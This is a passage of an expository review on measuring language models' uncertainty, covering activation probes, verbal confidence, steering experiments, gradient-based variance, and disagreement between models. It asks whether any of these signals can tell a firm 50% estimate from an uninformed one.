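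The extra judgement in Liu, Caciularu and colleagues' training is the model's estimate of whether its confidences match its samples, so it does not supply the missing second level. A model could assign high confidence to calling heads in exactly half of its samples and still have no information about which side the trick coin favours. Similarly, a model that correctly predicts its report spread predicts only how much its estimates vary between runs, and that variation may be zero for both coins.

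A second-order report would have to describe how the estimate would respond to evidence. If the model's beliefs match the gambler's, it would report that seeing one head would raise its estimate from 50% to 75% for the trick coin, but only to about 50.5% for the tested coin. A probability interval could also convey this if its width predicted the size of the change. For a bill, the model could state how far its estimate would move if the main sponsor withdrew support.

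A model can report how much its estimate would change if it saw certain evidence. An experimenter can check this report by supplying the evidence in a separate conversation, so that the model can't produce a number to fit its earlier prediction. As a control, the experimenter should also ask another model to predict the first model's changes. If it does equally well, the first model's report may come from general knowledge of how estimates ought to change. The report would still be just as useful to someone deciding whether to look for more evidence.

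Gupta and colleagues studied an instruction-tuned Llama model that discounted old coin flips so quickly that, after a hundred evenly split flips, one more head would move its estimate from 50% to 77%. If the model predicted that jump, its report would match its own behavior exactly but express far more doubt than a hundred flips justify.

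## What do internal signals and multiple models add?

A model computes much more than the text of its answers and its reports about them. At every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, and the last layer's activations determine the token probabilities. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, order the places to look for uncertainty from activations, through token probabilities, to the meanings of the sampled answers. Each step can erase differences between cases but can't create them, so two cases that look the same in the answers may still differ in the activations. In one of their examples, a small Qwen model's samples agree on a wrong answer to a maths question while its activations resemble those that go with uncertainty.

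Token probabilities are enough to tell the settled model from the divided one, because the divided model's probability of "yes" moves away from 50% once its reasoning commits it to a view. Two estimates that have the same token probabilities but differ in firmness are harder to tell apart.

### Reading a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total to a probability:

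P(correct) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer after a chosen token, w and b are the numbers the probe learns, and σ converts any total to a number between 0 and 1. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes two common versions. One uses the activations after the model's answer, and the other uses those after the question but before the answer. To train either version, a researcher grades the model's answers and adjusts w and b, but not the model's own weights, to lower the log loss on the grades.

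Each grade is a single outcome, so this training can't teach a probe how firm its estimates are.

### Knowable and unknowable tokens

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tried to separate two reasons a model may be unsure of the next token. It may be unsure how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in" because it doesn't know the country, and it may be equally unsure how to continue "Vänern is" because many continuations are reasonable. They used a much larger model to tell these cases apart. If the larger model was nearly certain of the next token, they counted the small model's uncertainty as lack of knowledge.

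The small model was LLaMA 7B, and the larger ones had 30 and 65 billion parameters. The main text came from Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, so the larger model couldn't have memorized them. To stop the probe from relying on the small model's overall uncertainty, the researchers used only tokens where that model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. The larger model's entropy was either close to zero or in the same range, and the probe had to predict which. They also balanced the two groups by the preceding token, because the token after a full stop is hard for almost any model to predict.

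The probe trained only on Wikipedia, but it also worked on other kinds of text. The table gives its AUROC.

| Test text | Predicting the 30B model | Predicting the 65B model |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Stack Exchange questions and answers | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Computer code | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The small model's own entropy scored only 0.54 on Wikipedia. This is strong evidence that activations can separate cases that are almost tied in the output. The task was easier than a practical one, though, because the researchers left out tokens where the larger model's entropy was intermediate. Including them lowered accuracy on Wikipedia from about 85% to about 75%.

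Using a larger model as the standard can also mislabel tokens. If both models lack a fact, the token counts as unknowable, an error that Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge. If the larger model is certain of something false, the token counts as knowable. The probe therefore predicts the larger model's confidence, which often but not always indicates that an answer exists.

They also tried a method that needs no probe. They took a passage that stopped just before an uncertain token, completed a copy of it with one of the model's own guesses, and placed the copy before the original as a separate document. If the model lacks a fact, a document that supplies one should influence its prediction, but if many continuations are reasonable, another document's choice shouldn't matter much.

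A small model trained on artificial questions behaved this way. Some questions had a fixed answer that it hadn't memorized, and others had a new random answer each time. At first, it gave the two possible answers nearly equal probability on both kinds of question. After seeing one answer, it copied that answer for the first kind, but its prediction hardly changed for the second. With real text, the method separated the two kinds of token less well. Its AUROC was 0.68 to 0.71 for LLaMA 7B, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for entropy, and close to chance for the Pythia models.

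### Probes and trained confidence

Later studies have mostly used activations to predict mistakes. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to state a confidence p after its answer. The reward was 1 − (1 − p)² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, which is one point for being right, minus the Brier score in either case. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy barely changed. The activations already contained a weak confidence signal before training, and Guo and colleagues conclude that training mainly taught the model to express it.

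In a second version, the model wrote a marker during its reasoning whenever it was unsure. The system then used a probe on the activations around the first marker to decide whether to look up more information. It did so for 88% of wrong answers, compared with 15% before training. However, the probe's training labels showed only whether the final answer was wrong, not whether new information would have changed it.

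### How a model arrives at its stated confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether stated confidence is simply a readout of the token probabilities. Working mainly with Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions, they showed the model a question and its own answer, then asked it to choose a confidence level such as "Almost certain".

The researchers measured how activations at the line break right after the answer differed between high-confidence and low-confidence cases. Adding this difference to the activations at the same position in new cases raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered that confidence. The same change one token later had no effect. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so the model had begun to evaluate its answer before it processed the request for a confidence level.

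Researchers copied the line break's activations from one question to another to rule out that it merely stored the answer's content. Copying from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, even though the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Copying between cases with similar confidence had no comparable effect.

Token probabilities explained only 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence of a richer evaluation of the answer. Stated confidence does reflect more than token probabilities, but the rest of the variance could come from a tendency to give high confidence on certain subjects rather than from the quality of the answer. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for the average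 log probability of the answer's tokens.

They call their findings consistent with a "second-order" account of confidence, a neuroscience term for the view that confidence comes from a separate evaluation of a decision. This differs from second-order uncertainty, because a model could evaluate its answer separately and still produce only one number, the chance that the answer is right.

### Does confidence affect what a model does?

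In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an option not to answer. Confidence from the first round predicted which questions a model would decline in the second. Stated confidence and confidence calculated from token probabilities each helped predict this, even after accounting for the other. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4.

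The researchers then altered Gemma's activations. Without any change, the model declined 28.2% of questions. Pushing the activations towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and pushing them towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

This large effect is weaker evidence about confidence than it seems. The researchers found the direction to push in by comparing cases where Gemma strongly favored its best answer over declining with cases where it did so only weakly. Pushing in that direction should change how often Gemma declines, whether or not the direction represents confidence. Their statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to probability shifting from declining to the real answers. But Gemma chooses the option with the highest probability, so that shift is almost the same as declining less often. A cleaner test would use a direction taken from the first round, when declining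 wasn't an option.

The activations just before the answer also provided little extra information about whether it would be right. Predicting correctness from them gave an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 from Gemma's token probabilities. So hidden knowledge of the right answer doesn't seem to guide the decision to decline.

### Many models, or one model with altered weights

Another way to distinguish between equal estimates is to change the model and see whether the estimate changes. Many settings of a network's weights may fit its training data about equally well. If they give different estimates for a new question, the training data didn't determine the answer. The ideal test would be to train a large ensemble of models and compare their estimates, but training even one large language model is expensive.

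Low-rank fine-tuning reduces the resources an ensemble needs. Each member keeps the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 correction is the product of a 4,096-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,096 matrix, so it has 65,536 adjustable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* notes that such ensembles improve calibration but are still resource-intensive. Their members also share everything the original model learned in pretraining, including its mistakes.

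Two older shortcuts are hard to use with language models, according to *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*. Dropout switches off random parts of a network, but it requires a network trained that way. The Laplace approximation puts a bell curve around the trained weights, but calculating its width requires training data that developers rarely release.

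The paper's own shortcut uses the gradient g, which lists how much an estimate p would change if each weight changed slightly. If the uncertainty about the weights has covariance Σ, then for small changes

Var(p) ≈ gᵀΣg

Nobody knows Σ for a large language model, so the method assumes that every weight is equally and independently uncertain. The variance is then proportional to the sum of the squared gradients. If the same small changes to the weights typically move one 50% estimate three times as far as another, the first has nine times the variance. The method needs only one extra calculation per answer and was 46 to 107 times faster than the sampling-based methods in the paper's comparison.

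On small artificial problems, the results had rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.99 with those of a much more thorough calculation. On four language models, the gradient measure was close to chance at predicting errors on TriviaQA (AUROC 0.52) and slightly better on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions (0.55). Combining it with p(1 − p), the measure of aleatoric uncertainty, raised the TruthfulQA AUROC to 0.63, compared with 0.55 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

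These scores don't test firmness, and the gradient measure also depends on p itself. For a yes-or-no answer, the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of its log-odds. If the log-odds of two estimates are equally sensitive to the weights, a 50% estimate gets about 28 times the variance of a 95% estimate. Tests of the measure should therefore compare estimates with the same p. Because the measure's scale is unknown, it can rank one model's estimates but can't give a range such as "40% to 60%".

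In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) calculated the gradient measure and two measures based only on token probabilities at every token of a model's reasoning. A classifier used the shape of the resulting curves to predict whether the final answer would be right. Its AUROC was as high as 0.807 on school maths problems, but only 0.519 on logic puzzles for the same model. The gradient measure was slightly less predictive than the other two.

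### What disagreement measures

Models from different developers are easier to compare because somebody has already trained them. *Complementing Self-Consistency* sampled answers from five models of similar size and calculated, for each model:

disagreement score = (average similarity among its own answers) − (average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers)

A model's score is 1 if it always gives the same answer and the other models always give different ones. The score helps catch confident mistakes that can't be detected by sampling the same model repeatedly. Among the 5% of cases where a model's own answers varied least, the score was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

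The formula works much less well when a model is guessing. Suppose one model splits evenly between "head" and "tail" for "kichwa", while all the others correctly say "head". If identical answers count as 1 and different answers as 0, both averages are 0.5, so the score is zero. If the model says "head" 60% of the time, its score is −0.08. The paper reports that the score separated right answers from wrong ones less well as a model's own answers became more varied, as one would expect from the formula. The score was most informative when there was only one right answer, which is consistent with the poor results of probes and ensembles on ambiguous questions.

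Disagreement between models shows how much an answer depends on which model is used. That may be a good reason for a user to doubt the answer, but it doesn't show that any of the models is uncertain, because five models could each produce a different estimate with little uncertainty.

Agreement between models is harder to interpret because models trained on similar text share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models from different companies gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, so shared mistakes may become more of a problem as models improve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared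 with 90.5% for the best single model. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 98% of the time.

The Colombian study also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and concludes that the group "knows" the answer. That figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because on questions with four options, at least one of 15 independent random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

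A credal set formed from several models has the same weakness, since shared mistakes make its intervals too narrow.

### Is text alone enough?

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) argue that nobody can reliably tell from text alone whether a model is reporting a fact or making one up. They recommend that developers also release the entropy of each token. They support this with an experiment and two theorems, whose core steps they checked by computer.

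The first theorem concerns questions such as "What did Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude?" An honest model should give the conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't. The model receives the same question in both cases, so it gives each response with the same probability in both. It therefore can't give the right answer more than half the time when the study exists and also decline more than half the time when it doesn't.

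The proof is correct, but it applies to internal signals as well as text. The same model with the same input has the same activations and token entropy in both worlds, so releasing the entropy wouldn't help. In practice, the training text would probably differ between the two worlds, and so would the trained models, but then their written answers could differ too.

The second theorem assumes that a supervisor lacks the resources to check a particular claim and therefore gives it the same reward whether or not it is true. A model then can't learn from those rewards when to make the claim. It might still learn from claims that the supervisor can check and apply the lesson elsewhere, as models trained to state their confidence have partly done. Mason and Anand say that their results depend on their definitions. Their argument about layers of supervisors excludes further questions to the model,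 so it doesn't apply to an experimenter who adds evidence to the prompt and sees how the estimate changes.

In the experiment, four small models received 100 questions with known answers and 100 with none, many of them about invented people, events or papers. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.757 across all the models. According to the methods appendix, this measures how well entropy separates the two kinds of question, rather than right responses from wrong ones. The practical gain was modest. When a supervisor could check 30% of responses, choosing them by entropy raised overall accuracy to 90.2%, compared with 87.6% when choosing by length.

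The paper is also inconsistent about what entropy indicates. Some passages associate made-up answers with low entropy, but one figure shows high entropy for them. The paper does acknowledge that the entropy signal is reversed for citations, because a model can invent a reference fluently, and that "I don't know" can have the same low entropy as a confidently stated fact.

### Why did stated confidence come out backwards?

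In Mason and Anand's tests, stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.28 to 0.36, so models tended to be more confident when they were wrong. On standard question sets, stated confidence from Gemma, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.86. The standard sets contained only questions with answers, while half of Mason and Anand's questions had none, and many of those invited the model to make something up.

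Refusals may explain part of the reversal. A model that answers an unanswerable question with "I don't know" may well state low confidence, yet that response counts as correct. The models' responses were right 75.8% of the time overall. Even if they got every answerable question right, they must have correctly declined at least 52% of the unanswerable ones, so at least 34% of all correct responses were refusals. If that share were 34%, every refusal had lower confidence than every made-up answer, and confidence did not differ between real and made-up facts, the AUROC would be 0.66 × 0.5, or 0.33, which is in the middle of the reported range.

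Mason and Anand report that confidence was higher for plausible inventions than for facts, so refusals may not be the whole explanation. But their methods appendix doesn't describe how they collected or scored stated confidence. The result is a good reason to be cautious about stated confidence on questions with false premises, but it isn't evidence that stated confidence is generally higher when a model is wrong.

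### Can any of these signals separate the two coins?

Token entropy can't distinguish the gambler's well-tested coin from the trick coin, because both estimates are 50%. A probe trained to predict whether an answer is correct should also give both coins the same score, since a guess of "heads" is right half the time in each case. The model's stated confidence in that guess should also be the same for both coins, however the model computes it. These signals can be very useful for finding errors, but they measure first-order uncertainty.

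The probe for knowable tokens and the comparisons between models or weights can also separate a coin flip from a model's 50% on "kichwa", because a better-trained model would know the word. They therefore give evidence about how far an estimate would move with more training, which is one part of second-order uncertainty. But a larger model and every member of a well-trained ensemble would still give 50% for the trick coin.

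The method that adds a possible answer to the prompt is the only one here that could separate the two coins, because it measures an update. A probe could also separate them if it were trained on the right target. An experimenter could collect many estimates of 50%, measure how far each one moves after the same new evidence, and train a probe to predict that movement from activations recorded before the evidence. Altering those activations would then test whether the model uses the signal. If they represent firmness, the size of the update should change while the first estimate stays at 50%.
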